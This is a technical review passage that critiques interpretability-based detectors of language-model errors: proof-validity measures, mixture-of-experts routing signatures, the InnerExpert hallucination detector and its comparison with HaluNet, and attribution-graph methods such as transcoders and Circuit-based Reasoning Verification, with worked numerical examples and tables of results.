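Each accuracy comes from one measure at one layer with one threshold. For the single test set, Noël chose the threshold on separate validation data and tested it once on a fifth of the proofs. Nested cross-validation repeats the test on five different parts of the data, each time choosing the measure, layer and threshold using only the other parts. Always answering "invalid" would be right about 57% of the time.

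Noël also reports accuracies of 85.9% to 95.6%, but chose the threshold for these on the same proofs used for testing. Noël attributes the gap between these and the cross-validated accuracies to calibration rather than overfitting, since the classifier has only one adjustable number. But five measures (the four above and the unscaled energy behind smoothness) and 32 layers give 160 combinations, and picking the best one also fits the classifier to the data. A threshold chosen for one model also doesn't work on others. The threshold for Llama-3.1-8B gave only 49% to 52% accuracy on three other models, and Noël estimates that a new model needs about 50 labelled proofs.

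High-frequency energy was lower for valid proofs in all the models. Smoothness is harder to interpret. Its formula only allows values between 0 and 1, but the reported averages for invalid proofs include 1.012 for Llama-3.2-3B and −0.144 for Phi-3.5-mini, so the calculation must have differed from the formula. The effect of validity on smoothness also varied, as valid proofs were smoother than invalid ones in the late layers of Phi-3.5-mini but less smooth in the middle layers of the Llama models.

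### Whether length, style or labels explain the separation

Some of the labels depend on the method under test. When a model's measure classified a proof as valid but Lean had rejected it, Noël examined the disagreement and often concluded that the proof was sound and had failed for a technical reason, such as a timeout or a missing import. The main results count 33 to 51 of these proofs per model as valid. Relabelling 39 proofs for Llama-3.1-8B could account for up to 8.6 percentage points of accuracy.

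Lean can reject a sound proof, but the correction changed labels in only one direction and only where this helped the method. It also left the models with different labels, with 205 valid proofs for Phi-3.5-mini and 187 for Qwen2.5-7B, although a proof's validity can't depend on which model processes it. In an audit of 51 relabelled proofs, 13.7% were incomplete attempts containing an admission of failure.

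Authorship is a more serious problem. In the original data, every valid proof came from a person and every invalid one from a model, so the measures could be detecting differences in style. One of Noël's two controls compared 16 relabelled model-written proofs with 16 model-written proofs that contained real errors. Only connectivity at the final layer separated them (d = 1.30). But the relabelled proofs were selected because the method had classified them as valid, so some difference in the measures was to be expected.

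In the other, more informative control, Noël damaged 40 human-written proofs by deleting steps or inserting the wrong lemmas, which kept the author's style but broke the logic. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average high-frequency energy at the last layer was 0.331 for the intact proofs and 0.378 for the damaged ones (d = 1.10). In the main data, the corresponding averages were 0.332 for valid proofs and 0.450 for invalid ones. Damaging the logic therefore reproduced about 40% of the original gap, and differences in authorship, length or other properties may account for the rest. Even the 40% might not be due to logic alone, because a proof with a missing step or an irrelevant lemma is also an unusual text.

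Proof length does not seem to be the main explanation, because accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B was between 91% and 98% in each of five length groups, from under 50 tokens to over 400. These figures would be more convincing if the share of valid proofs in each group were also given, since a classifier can reach high accuracy by always predicting the same label in a group where nearly all the proofs have that label.

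The effect size varied more clearly with the number of steps, falling from a d of 6.69 for one-step proofs to 1.31 for proofs with seven or more. A one-step proof contains almost no reasoning, so such a large effect suggests that the measures respond to how proofs are written. The effect was also smaller outside formal proofs. On 227 ordinary written solutions to mathematics problems, d was 0.78 for Llama-3.2-1B, and the classifier was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for always choosing the more common label.

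The best evidence that the measures are useful comes from an experiment in which models wrote all the proofs. Llama-3.1-8B produced 16 attempts at each problem, and Noël used high-frequency energy to choose one. The chosen proof was correct for 34.2% of the problems, compared with 22.4% for a random choice and 29.8% for the attempt with the highest probability. Combining high-frequency energy with probability raised this to 37.1%. The improvement can't be due to human authorship, but it could still be due to differences in style between a model's good and bad attempts.

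### The content that attention moves

All these methods use attention weights, but what a head adds to the residual stream also depends on the value vectors that it averages with those weights. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a token with value vector (0.1, 0) and 0.1 on a token with value vector (0, 5). The tokens contribute (0.09, 0) and (0, 0.5), so the second contributes more than five times as much as the first with a ninth of the weight. On an attention map, the head would appear to rely almost entirely on the first token.

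Two heads can also have identical attention maps but move different information. At the end of "The capital of France is", one head might copy the country's identity from "France" while another copies only that the word is a noun. The lookback ratio, the eigenvalues of the map and TOHA's distances would be the same for both. By the later layers, the hidden state at "France" also contains information from earlier words, so a head attending to that position may be copying information about those words instead.

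High-frequency energy, spectral entropy and smoothness use hidden states, but they measure how the states vary between connected tokens, not what each head transferred. None of the summaries isolates what the feedforward blocks add to the residual stream, including any facts they retrieve. A model can attend to the right sentence of a document and still give a wrong answer because of how it processes the information afterwards.

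## Which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's choices are easy to record. They show which feedforward blocks processed each token, but not what those blocks added. The choices could indicate what kind of text the model is processing, or whether the text is unlike anything in its training data.

### The router

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, define the output of an expert layer for one token as

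g = softmax(W h)

output = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), summed over the k experts with the largest gᵢ

where h is the token's rescaled hidden state, W is the router's matrix, with one row per expert, and Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The model runs only the first two experts, multiplies their outputs by 0.64 and 0.24, and adds the results to the residual stream. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and a k of 8, so it uses about 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for each token.

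Training usually penalises uneven use of experts, because otherwise the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and the others learn little. Averaged over varied text, each expert should therefore receive a similar number of tokens, so a useful summary has to capture how expert use on a particular text differs from that average.

### Building a routing signature

A routing signature counts how often each expert acted in each layer and divides by the layer's total:

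sₗₑ = Aₗₑ / Σⱼ Aₗⱼ

where Aₗₑ is the number of tokens that layer l sent to expert e. If three tokens use experts 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 2, the counts for four experts are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the shares are 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. Joining the shares from OLMoE's 16 layers gives 16 × 64 = 1,024 numbers, whatever the length of the text.

The signature leaves out the order of the tokens, the routing probabilities, and which experts processed the same token. For example, if one token uses experts 1 and 2 and the next uses 3 and 4, the signature is the same as if the first had used 1 and 3 and the next 2 and 4.

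The term comes from *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026). The paper gives each expert's expected share under uniform routing as k/E, where E is the number of experts, or 8/64 for OLMoE. But that is the chance that a given token uses a given expert. A text of T tokens produces 8T selections, and each expert receives 8T/64 of them on average, so the expected share is 1/64, or about 0.016. Shares of 8/64 would add up to 8 across a layer instead of 1. The error doesn't affect the paper's similarity scores, which come from measured shares.

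### Four kinds of prompt

Avinash wrote 80 prompts, 20 each for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions, and had an instruction-tuned OLMoE generate 32 tokens for each. Avinash then measured the cosine similarity between each pair of prompts' expert shares at each layer and averaged it over the layers. The mean similarity was 0.84 for prompts in the same category and 0.62 for prompts in different categories (d = 1.44). The separation was weakest in the early layers and strongest around layer 13. Logistic regression on the expert shares identified a prompt's category with 92.5% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation, compared with 25% for guessing.

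One control randomly permuted the expert assignments within each layer. The other chose experts uniformly at random but kept each layer's total number of selections. Similarity under this balanced random routing fell between the different-category and same-category averages, and Avinash concludes that load balancing alone can't explain the pattern.

That baseline rises with text length, however, because random counts even out over more tokens, making two randomly routed texts more alike. For OLMoE, the expected cosine between two such texts of T tokens is roughly T / (T + 7), which is 0.82 for 32 tokens and 0.95 for 128. The gap between the two measured averages is therefore better evidence of a difference between categories than how either average compares with the baseline.

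The sample is also small. The 92.5% accuracy represents 74 correct out of 80 prompts, with only 16 prompts in each test fold. Avinash tested a single model and acknowledges this limit. The most serious gap is the lack of a text-only baseline, because requests for code and requests for stories use different words, and so do the answers. In Nabi's comparison of mathematics problems with factual questions, word counts alone separated the two groups almost perfectly. Avinash's results show that routing differs between these categories, but not that it provides information beyond what is in the text.

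### How much of the text survives in the routing

A record of which experts a model uses for each token can be enough to reconstruct almost all of the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that has 24 layers of 32 experts and uses four experts per layer for each token. They trained a decoder on these records for 100 million tokens of web text, without hidden states or routing probabilities. On new 32-token passages, the decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that used each token's record separately recovered 63.1%.

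A layer can choose four of 32 experts in 35,960 ways, so the choices across 24 layers could carry up to 363 bits per token. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate a tighter limit of 206 bits from the choices they observed. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. A routing signature adds up the choices over all tokens and so loses much of this detail, but it probably still reflects which words a text contains.

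Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain the link between routing and hidden states. The router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so for two tokens with hidden states h and h′,

‖Wh − Wh′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖h − h′‖

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch any vector. Tokens with similar hidden states therefore get similar router scores. The reverse doesn't hold, because W can also map very different hidden states to similar scores. The researchers confirmed this pattern in five models, for single tokens and for whole passages. A routing signature is thus a coarse description of where a text's hidden states lie, and has no independent source of information about the task.

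The set of experts a model uses also doesn't identify a method of solving a problem. Wang and colleagues collected solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems from 60 models and measured how three mixture-of-experts models routed these texts. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections. These sets overlapped by about 60% both when different models had solved the same problem and when one model had solved different problems, so the experts used depended about as much on which model wrote the solution as on which problem it solved.

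Routing during the prompt can differ from routing during the answer. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to process an exam question as it did to process a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Expert use diverged once the model began answering the question, so a signature computed from the prompt alone would not have shown the difference.

### InnerExpert's six routing signals

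InnerExpert, the hallucination detector that Fonseca and colleagues designed, computes six routing signals in each layer and updates them after every generated token:

| Signal | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | −Σ gᵢ ln gᵢ | How evenly the router spreads its probability |
| Expert hidden score | Σ gᵢφᵢ over the selected experts | How varied the selected experts' outputs have been |
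| Expert similarity | Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢgⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over the selected experts | How far the selected experts agree |
| Expert usage | uᵢ = cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ | Each expert's share of the work so far |
| Gini impurity | 1 − Σ uᵢ² | How evenly the experts share the work |
| Inverse Herfindahl index | 1 / Σ uᵢ² | The effective number of experts |

Here eᵢ is the output of expert i for the current token, and cᵢ is the sum of the expert's routing probabilities over the tokens that used it. The number φᵢ is the average logarithm of the singular values of a covariance matrix built from the expert's outputs so far. It is low when those outputs largely repeat one another.

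Most of InnerExpert's vector is expert usage, which is a routing signature weighted by probability. The vector also includes a similar score for the ordinary hidden states and LLM-Check's attention score for every head. The paper's formula gives 1,376 numbers per token for OLMoE, of which 1,024 are usage shares. It gives 4,530 for Gemma 4 26B, a larger open model from Google with 30 layers, each with 128 routed experts and one shared expert. Both totals are slightly higher than the counts the paper reports.

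These signals are based on the idea that a model lacks knowledge when its router spreads probability widely or its experts produce different outputs. But the expert similarity score depends on the size of the routing probabilities as well as the similarity of the outputs. If two experts with probabilities of 0.64 and 0.24 have unrelated outputs, with a cosine of 0, the score is 0.64² + 0.24² = 0.47. If two experts with probabilities of 0.3 each have identical outputs, the score is only (0.3 + 0.3)² = 0.36. A low score can therefore mean that the router spread its probability widely, even if the selected experts have similar outputs.

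### Two signals with the same information

Gini impurity and the inverse Herfindahl index both depend only on S = Σ uᵢ². For shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, S is 0.375, the Gini impurity is 0.625 and the inverse Herfindahl index is 2.67. Either one determines the other:

inverse Herfindahl = 1 / (1 − Gini)

The two numbers rise and fall together, so at a single layer and token they rank all texts in the same order and have the same AUROC. Using both doesn't help a decision tree, since any split on one has an equivalent split on the other. It might help a linear classifier slightly, because the relationship between the two numbers is nonlinear.

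Gini impurity and the inverse Herfindahl index can rank texts differently after averaging over layers or tokens. For example, S might be 0.1 and 0.5 at two layers for one text, and 0.25 at both layers for another. The average Gini impurity is then 0.70 for the first text and 0.75 for the second, but the average inverse Herfindahl index is 6 for the first and 4 for the second. This can explain why the two signals have different AUROCs in Fonseca and colleagues' results.

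### Training and testing InnerExpert

Fonseca and colleagues took 2,318 training questions from 2024 and 2025 from RealtimeQA, a platform that publishes questions about current events. Each host model answered every question twice, once with supporting evidence in the prompt and once without. Another language model, GLM-5.1, compared each answer with the evidence, labelled it as hallucinated or not, and marked the unsupported words. The researchers then trained several kinds of classifier on single tokens and gave each answer the score of its highest-scoring token.

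To check the judge, one person labelled 200 of the answers without knowing the judge's labels, and agreed with it on 86.5%. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the judge marked an answer as hallucinated but the person considered it grounded. Both the detectors' training and their test scores rely on the judge's labels.

The tests used 365 RealtimeQA questions from January to June 2026 and 200 questions from each of four other datasets. The table shows average AUROCs across the five datasets. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, and Semantic Energy scores an answer by comparing it with five sampled answers.

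| Detector | OLMoE, answers | Gemma, answers | OLMoE, tokens | Gemma, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnerExpert, XGBoost | 0.882 | 0.912 | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| InnerExpert, small neural network | 0.874 | 0.896 | 0.754 | 0.730 |
| InnerExpert, logistic regression | 0.865 | 0.892 | 0.762 | 0.725 |
| HaluNet | 0.851 | 0.901 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Semantic Energy | 0.866 | 0.475 | not applicable | not applicable |
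| Entropy of the output | 0.381 | 0.604 | 0.639 | 0.541 |

InnerExpert with XGBoost had the highest average score for whole answers on both models. The best InnerExpert classifier also scored 0.12 higher than output entropy on OLMoE's tokens and 0.21 higher on Gemma's, which helps locate an error within an answer.

XGBoost ranked answers well, but with the threshold that worked best on the training data, its F1 score on Gemma was only 0.55 for answers and 0.28 for tokens. The small neural network ranked answers slightly less well but had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.68.

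InnerExpert is also slow for a method that needs no extra samples. Generating 100 tokens with OLMoE took 1.15 seconds normally and 3.50 seconds with InnerExpert. For Gemma, the time rose from 3.83 to 9.38 seconds. Extracting the signals, which include singular values for each expert's outputs, took most of the extra time. Extracting only router entropy and usage shares would probably be much faster.

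### No single signal works on both models

Fonseca and colleagues also tested each routing signal separately. For expert usage, which is a list of shares, they appear to have used the entropy. The table gives average AUROCs for whole answers.

| Signal | OLMoE | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Expert hidden score | 0.693 | 0.722 |
| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Entropy of expert usage | 0.613 | 0.884 |
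| Gini impurity | 0.599 | 0.824 |
| Inverse Herfindahl index | 0.685 | 0.784 |

None of the signals was strong on both models. The entropy of expert usage nearly matched the full detector on Gemma but was weak on OLMoE. On Gemma, router entropy tended to be lower for hallucinated answers than for grounded ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Reversing the direction of the router entropy signal would give a score of 0.673 on Gemma but make it worse than chance on OLMoE.

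Evidence from other tasks is also modest. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), the entropy of an ordinary router's expert selection distinguished questions in a familiar dataset from those in four unfamiliar ones with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.68. A modified router that also estimated the variance of its scores reached up to 0.84. Wang and colleagues found that the router's highest probability fell, on average, when they shuffled or reversed the tokens of a text. Routing can therefore change when text is unusual, but this may not help detect false answers, which often look like ordinary text.

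The full classifier did better than any single signal. However, the paper has no comparison with a classifier that uses only the ordinary hidden-state and attention scores, so it is unclear how much the routing signals add.

### Evidence and length as shortcuts

A detector could do well on this training data just by recognising whether the prompt contained evidence, which an operator who supplies the evidence already knows. Gemma hallucinated in 85.4% of its answers without evidence and 13.3% of its answers with it, so a rule that considered only the presence of evidence would have an AUROC of 0.86. For OLMoE, the rates were 99.7% and 66.2%, and the same rule would have an AUROC of 0.80.

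The test sets seem to allow the same shortcut. The paper's main text describes answers without evidence for three of the sets, but its dataset table also lists 200 answers with evidence for each. For two of these sets, TruthfulQA and NQ-Open, the evidence was the reference answer itself. A stricter test would score answers with and without evidence separately. The most useful cases for a system that retrieves documents are the 13.3% of Gemma's answers that were wrong despite the evidence.

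Answer length could also be a shortcut. In the paper's examples, Gemma often answered in a few words when it had evidence ("Luke Humphries.") and in one or more full sentences when it didn't. The usage signals accumulate over the answer. After one token, at most nine experts in a Gemma layer have been used, and the number usually grows with each token. The entropy of expert usage could therefore partly measure length, which would be consistent with its much lower AUROC for single tokens on Gemma (0.591). Fonseca and colleagues tested no baseline that used only length or only the presence of evidence.

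### The comparison with HaluNet

*HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest trained competitor. It needs no router, so it also works on ordinary models. It combines the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, the average entropy of the next-token distributions, and the sequence of hidden states from one intermediate layer. A small convolutional network, which looks for patterns across neighbouring tokens, condenses the hidden states into one vector. HaluNet then learns how much weight to give each of the three.

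Tong and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.839 on SQuAD and 0.893 on TriviaQA, using Llama 3 8B with a supporting passage in the prompt. Logistic regression on the same kinds of feature reached 0.748 and 0.854.

The version of HaluNet that Fonseca and colleagues rebuilt has branches twice as wide as those that Tong and colleagues describe, and a learning rate ten times higher. These are the results for whole answers, with InnerExpert using XGBoost:

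| Test questions | OLMoE: InnerExpert | OLMoE: HaluNet | Gemma: InnerExpert | Gemma: HaluNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, 2026 | 0.928 | 0.953 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| SQuAD | 0.786 | 0.881 | 0.940 | 0.945 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.825 | 0.778 | 0.974 | 0.952 |
| NQ-Open | 0.926 | 0.842 | 0.865 | 0.835 |
| FreshQA | 0.943 | 0.804 | 0.843 | 0.836 |
| Average | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.912 | 0.901 |

On Gemma, the average difference is only 0.011, and InnerExpert's other four classifiers all had lower averages than HaluNet. On OLMoE, HaluNet did better on the 2026 questions and on SQuAD. InnerExpert's higher average comes from the other three datasets, where OLMoE gave only 19 to 22 grounded answers out of 400. With 19 grounded answers, ranking one of them differently can change the AUROC by up to 0.05. HaluNet also added only 8% to 10% to the generation time. InnerExpert's advantage is clearer for single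 tokens, which HaluNet doesn't score.

### What the router responds to

A routing share would be easier to interpret if each expert handled one recognisable subject. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested whether experts specialise this way by predicting which experts a token would use. Its simplest predictors relied on which experts most often processed a given token or pair of successive tokens.

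The researchers compared these with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few directions chosen from a very large set. Many of the directions correspond to a recognisable pattern in the text, such as words for injuries. The autoencoder for OLMoE had 32,768 features and used 32 for each token, while the one for gpt-oss-20b had 131,072 and used 128. The researchers also tried keeping the same number of the largest hidden-state entries or principal components.

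The table shows F1 scores for predicting whether a token used an expert, averaged over the experts in one layer of each model. Each token uses one expert in eight, so always predicting "yes" would score about 0.22.

| Predictor | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest hidden-state entries | 0.666 | 0.586 |
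| Largest principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The learned features were much better predictors than word statistics in gpt-oss-20b, but only moderately better in OLMoE. The gap in gpt-oss-20b generally widened with depth. At layer 4, pairs of tokens scored 0.535 and the features 0.569, while at layer 20 the scores were 0.411 and 0.789. The exception was layer 16, where the features scored only 0.439 and the autoencoder rebuilt the hidden states least accurately.

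These results help reconcile two earlier findings. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports that the experts used for most tokens in an early open model did not depend on context. Wang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b used similar experts for the word "apple" in everyday and programming contexts at the first layer, but that the experts differed more in later layers. They attribute the OpenMoE result to insufficient training.

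The advantage of learned features shows that routing depends on more than the last two words. It doesn't show that routing contains information beyond the text, since the hidden states are computed from the text. A text-only model with access to the whole passage might predict the experts just as well.

Lasy and colleagues then examined what each expert's features had in common. They had a language model describe the 20 most predictive features for each expert and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The features of an expert with a single subject would fall into one cluster, and random features would fall into about 17. The average was 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, so an expert's features are somewhat related but cover many subjects. For example, one expert in gpt-oss-20b responded to words for bruises, names of electronic components, punctuation in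 code and the endings of brand names.

RouterInterp turns such features into a written description of each expert. A second language model used the descriptions to predict whether an expert had processed marked tokens in new passages, with an F1 score of 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. The descriptions are far from complete, but they worked better than lists of each expert's most frequent tokens, which scored 0.30 and 0.34, and better than always predicting "yes", which would score 0.26.

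Experts without a clear subject can still produce signatures that distinguish tasks. Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and code, through gpt-oss-20b. Most experts received tokens from each source at close to the overall rate. A classifier such as Avinash's can add up small differences across 1,024 shares. But a larger share for one expert has no fixed meaning, because the increase could come from medical text in one prompt and from electronics in another.

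Shares also treat each expert as a single unit. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares the most important neurons for different kinds of text and finds differences within experts that routing alone can't explain. Two prompts could therefore have the same routing signature but rely on different neurons inside the same experts.

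## Graphs of what influenced what

An attribution graph shows what each feedforward block added and how later layers used it, information that a router's choices leave out. To build one, researchers split each block's output into small pieces, many of which have a recognisable meaning, and calculate how strongly each piece affected later pieces and the final prediction. Statistics of the graph can then serve as a summary vector.

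### Transcoders

The obvious pieces are neurons, the individual entries inside a feedforward block. But a neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the block with a wider network called a transcoder. It takes the block's input x and approximates the block's output:

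z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. Row i of W_enc, the encoder vector, determines what feature i responds to. Column i of W_dec, the decoder vector, is what the feature adds to the residual stream. Training minimises

‖F(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where F(x) is the block's true output. The second term penalises activity, so only a few features are active for any token. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but describes a hidden state, not what a block does to it.

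One feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small responded most strongly to tokens such as "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk", so it probably detects Polish and similar surnames. In a blind test on a larger model, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. They looked only at the texts that activated each feature most, so the test shows little about weaker activations.

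### From features to a graph

For two features at the same token, the direct effect of feature i on a later feature j is

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of i and eⱼ the encoder vector of j. The dot product is the same for every text, and only the activation zᵢ changes. An effect on a later token passes through attention heads, so it also depends on their attention weights.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, make three changes to a model before they draw the graph for a prompt:

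1. They replace the feedforward blocks with transcoder features.
2. They add an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between the block's true output and the transcoder's. The modified model then gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
3. They fix the attention weights, and the denominators of the rescaling steps, at their values from the original forward pass.

The input to each feature is now a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A node is a prompt token, an active feature, an error term or a candidate for the next token.

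In an invented graph for "The capital of France is", the token "France" activates feature A at 2, and "capital" activates feature B at 1. Both affect feature C. The fixed weights to C are 1.5 from A and 0.5 from B, so the edges are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. With an error term of −0.5, and ignoring constants, C receives 3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 3. The fixed weight from C to "Paris" is 0.6, so C adds 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to that token's score.

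Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so researchers prune them. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove 90% of the nodes while keeping 80% of the explained behaviour. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", their graph had one path from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another from the player's name to features about basketball. When they suppressed the features at the start of either path, the score of "basketball" fell sharply and the other path changed much less, as they had predicted from the graph.

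### The gap between the graph and the model

Transcoders only approximate the feedforward blocks they replace. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feedforward blocks in an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can add to the output of every later block, and used no error terms. The resulting model's top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of prompts, and ordinary transcoders matched less often. The test prompts were harder than average, because the researchers left out those where the original model was at least 80% confident.

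Error terms make the modified model's output match the original model's on the prompt, but the modified model may still reach that output by a different mechanism. Error terms also have no incoming edges, so part of the computation remains unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features in the original model. The effects were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

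Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also leaves out why a head attended to a particular token, though it includes the information the head moved. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that its main role was to direct attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since developed a way to explain attention weights in terms of features and add these explanations to the graph.

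It is also unclear how much transcoders improve on neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses a replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output passes through the graph's named units instead of error terms. With 10 to 100 active units, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than feedforward blocks reduced to a few neurons, but TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations, did not.

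### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Zhao and colleagues use TopK transcoders in Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which classifies each step of a written solution as correct or incorrect. CRV itself has four steps:

1. **Replace the feedforward blocks.** The researchers trained a transcoder for each of the 32 blocks in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 10 billion tokens of text. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps the 128 largest activations for each token.
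2. **Trace influence back from the output.** They start from the most probable next tokens, taking up to ten, and calculate which nodes influenced them.
3. **Prune and summarise.** They keep the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence, then compute statistics of the remaining graph.
4. **Classify.** A gradient-boosted classifier, which trains small decision trees one after another to correct the errors of the earlier ones, estimates whether the step is wrong.

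The paper describes the tracing as a greedy search along the strongest paths, adapted from Dunefsky and colleagues. But the software it uses computes the direct effect of every active feature, error term and input token on every other feature and on the output, according to the project page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*.

The statistics fall into three families and come to about 55 numbers for a 32-layer model:

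| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Global statistics | Number of active features; nodes left after pruning; probability of the top next token; output entropy |
| Node influence and activation | Average influence of a node; total influence of error terms; average and highest activation; number of features in each layer |
| Topology and paths | Sum of edge weights; density; centrality; number of separate parts; shortest path from an input token to the output |

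Density is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges. The invented graph above has seven nodes (two tokens, three features, an error term and "Paris") and six edges, so its density is 6 / (7 × 6) = 0.14. The shortest path from a token to the output has three edges. Centrality measures how much of the graph runs through one node. Feature C is connected to four of the six other nodes, so its degree centrality is 4 / 6 = 0.67.

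CRV builds its graph at the last token of a reasoning step, where the model is predicting what comes next. In the wrong step 7 × 14 = 98, the mistake was the decision to multiply, which the model made several tokens earlier. The graph therefore describes the model's computation after the mistake, not the decision to multiply.

Zhao and colleagues also built the graph just before each step. AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.687 on Boolean expressions and from 0.925 to 0.860 on arithmetic, but stayed at 0.70 on the GSM8K word problems. So much of the signal exists before the model has written any of the step. That part can't be a trace of an error already made in the step, and it may partly reflect how hard the step is.

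### Results on three kinds of problem

The researchers had Llama evaluate synthetic Boolean and arithmetic expressions and solve GSM8K problems. For the synthetic problems, they kept a step only if a larger Llama model and an automatic check gave it the same label. The larger model alone labelled the GSM8K steps. They discarded all steps after the first error in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation based on a wrong number counts as correct.

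| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Energy | 0.511 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Highest token probability | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.549 |
| Output entropy | 0.536 | 0.600 | 0.567 |
| Chain-of-Embedding, CoE-R | 0.532 | 0.585 | 0.524 |
| Chain-of-Embedding, CoE-C | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.536 |
| CoT-Kinetics | 0.536 | 0.608 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
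| Small neural-network probe | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |

These are AUROCs. Energy is a confidence score computed from the logits before the softmax. CoT-Kinetics, like Chain-of-Embedding, tracks how the hidden states change through the layers, but its AUROCs are within 0.01 of output entropy's on all three datasets.

CRV was clearly the best method in every column. But most of the other methods use no training, so the probes are the fairest comparison, and they did surprisingly badly. For Boolean expressions and GSM8K, the best layer for both probes was the embedding layer, where a token's vector contains nothing about its context. Averaging over all the tokens of a step may have hidden a brief signal, although a probe on the last token alone did slightly worse. The probes may also have overfitted, since the Boolean training set had only about 200 wrong steps and the linear probe had 4,096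 weights.

The classifier matters less than the statistics. Logistic regression on the same graph statistics scored 0.764, 0.895 and 0.738, better than the boosted trees on two of the three datasets. The Boolean scores are uncertain because the test set had only about 50 errors.

### What an alarm is worth

Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong. At a threshold low enough to catch 95% of these errors, CRV also flags 79% of the correct steps. In 100,000 steps, it would catch 190 of 200 errors and wrongly flag about 79,000 correct steps. About 1 in 400 flagged steps would be wrong, compared with 1 in 500 of all steps.

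GSM8K is not much better. There, 6.6% of all steps were wrong, and at the same detection rate, 7.8% of flagged steps would be wrong. Flagging is more useful on arithmetic, where about 3% of flagged steps would be wrong, two and a half times the share of errors among all steps. Averaged over thresholds, precision was about 1% for Boolean expressions, 29% for arithmetic and 14% for GSM8K.

### Which statistics matter

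Zhao and colleagues removed one family of statistics at a time and repeated the arithmetic test:

| Statistics used | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 0.925 | 37% |
| Without global statistics | 0.896 | 45% |
| Without node influence and activation | 0.883 | 49% |
| Without topology and paths | 0.909 | 39% |

The shape of the graph contributed least. Removing the statistics on density, centrality and paths lowered AUROC by only 0.016, although the other families of statistics may contain some of the same information. Several of the remaining statistics, such as the average activation, don't require a graph at all. Comparing the full classifier with one that used only these would show how much the compute-intensive tracing adds, but the paper doesn't do this.

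The total number of active features, one of the global statistics, may mainly measure length. Each transcoder keeps at most 128 features per token, so the total can reach 4,096 per token across the 32 layers and grows with the text. This total differed visibly between correct and incorrect steps. Length could help the classifier because long expressions are harder and because a wrong step is always the last one kept from its solution. CRV kept its lead when the researchers tested expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately, which is evidence that expression length isn't the whole explanation. That test doesn't control for how far into the solution a step comes.

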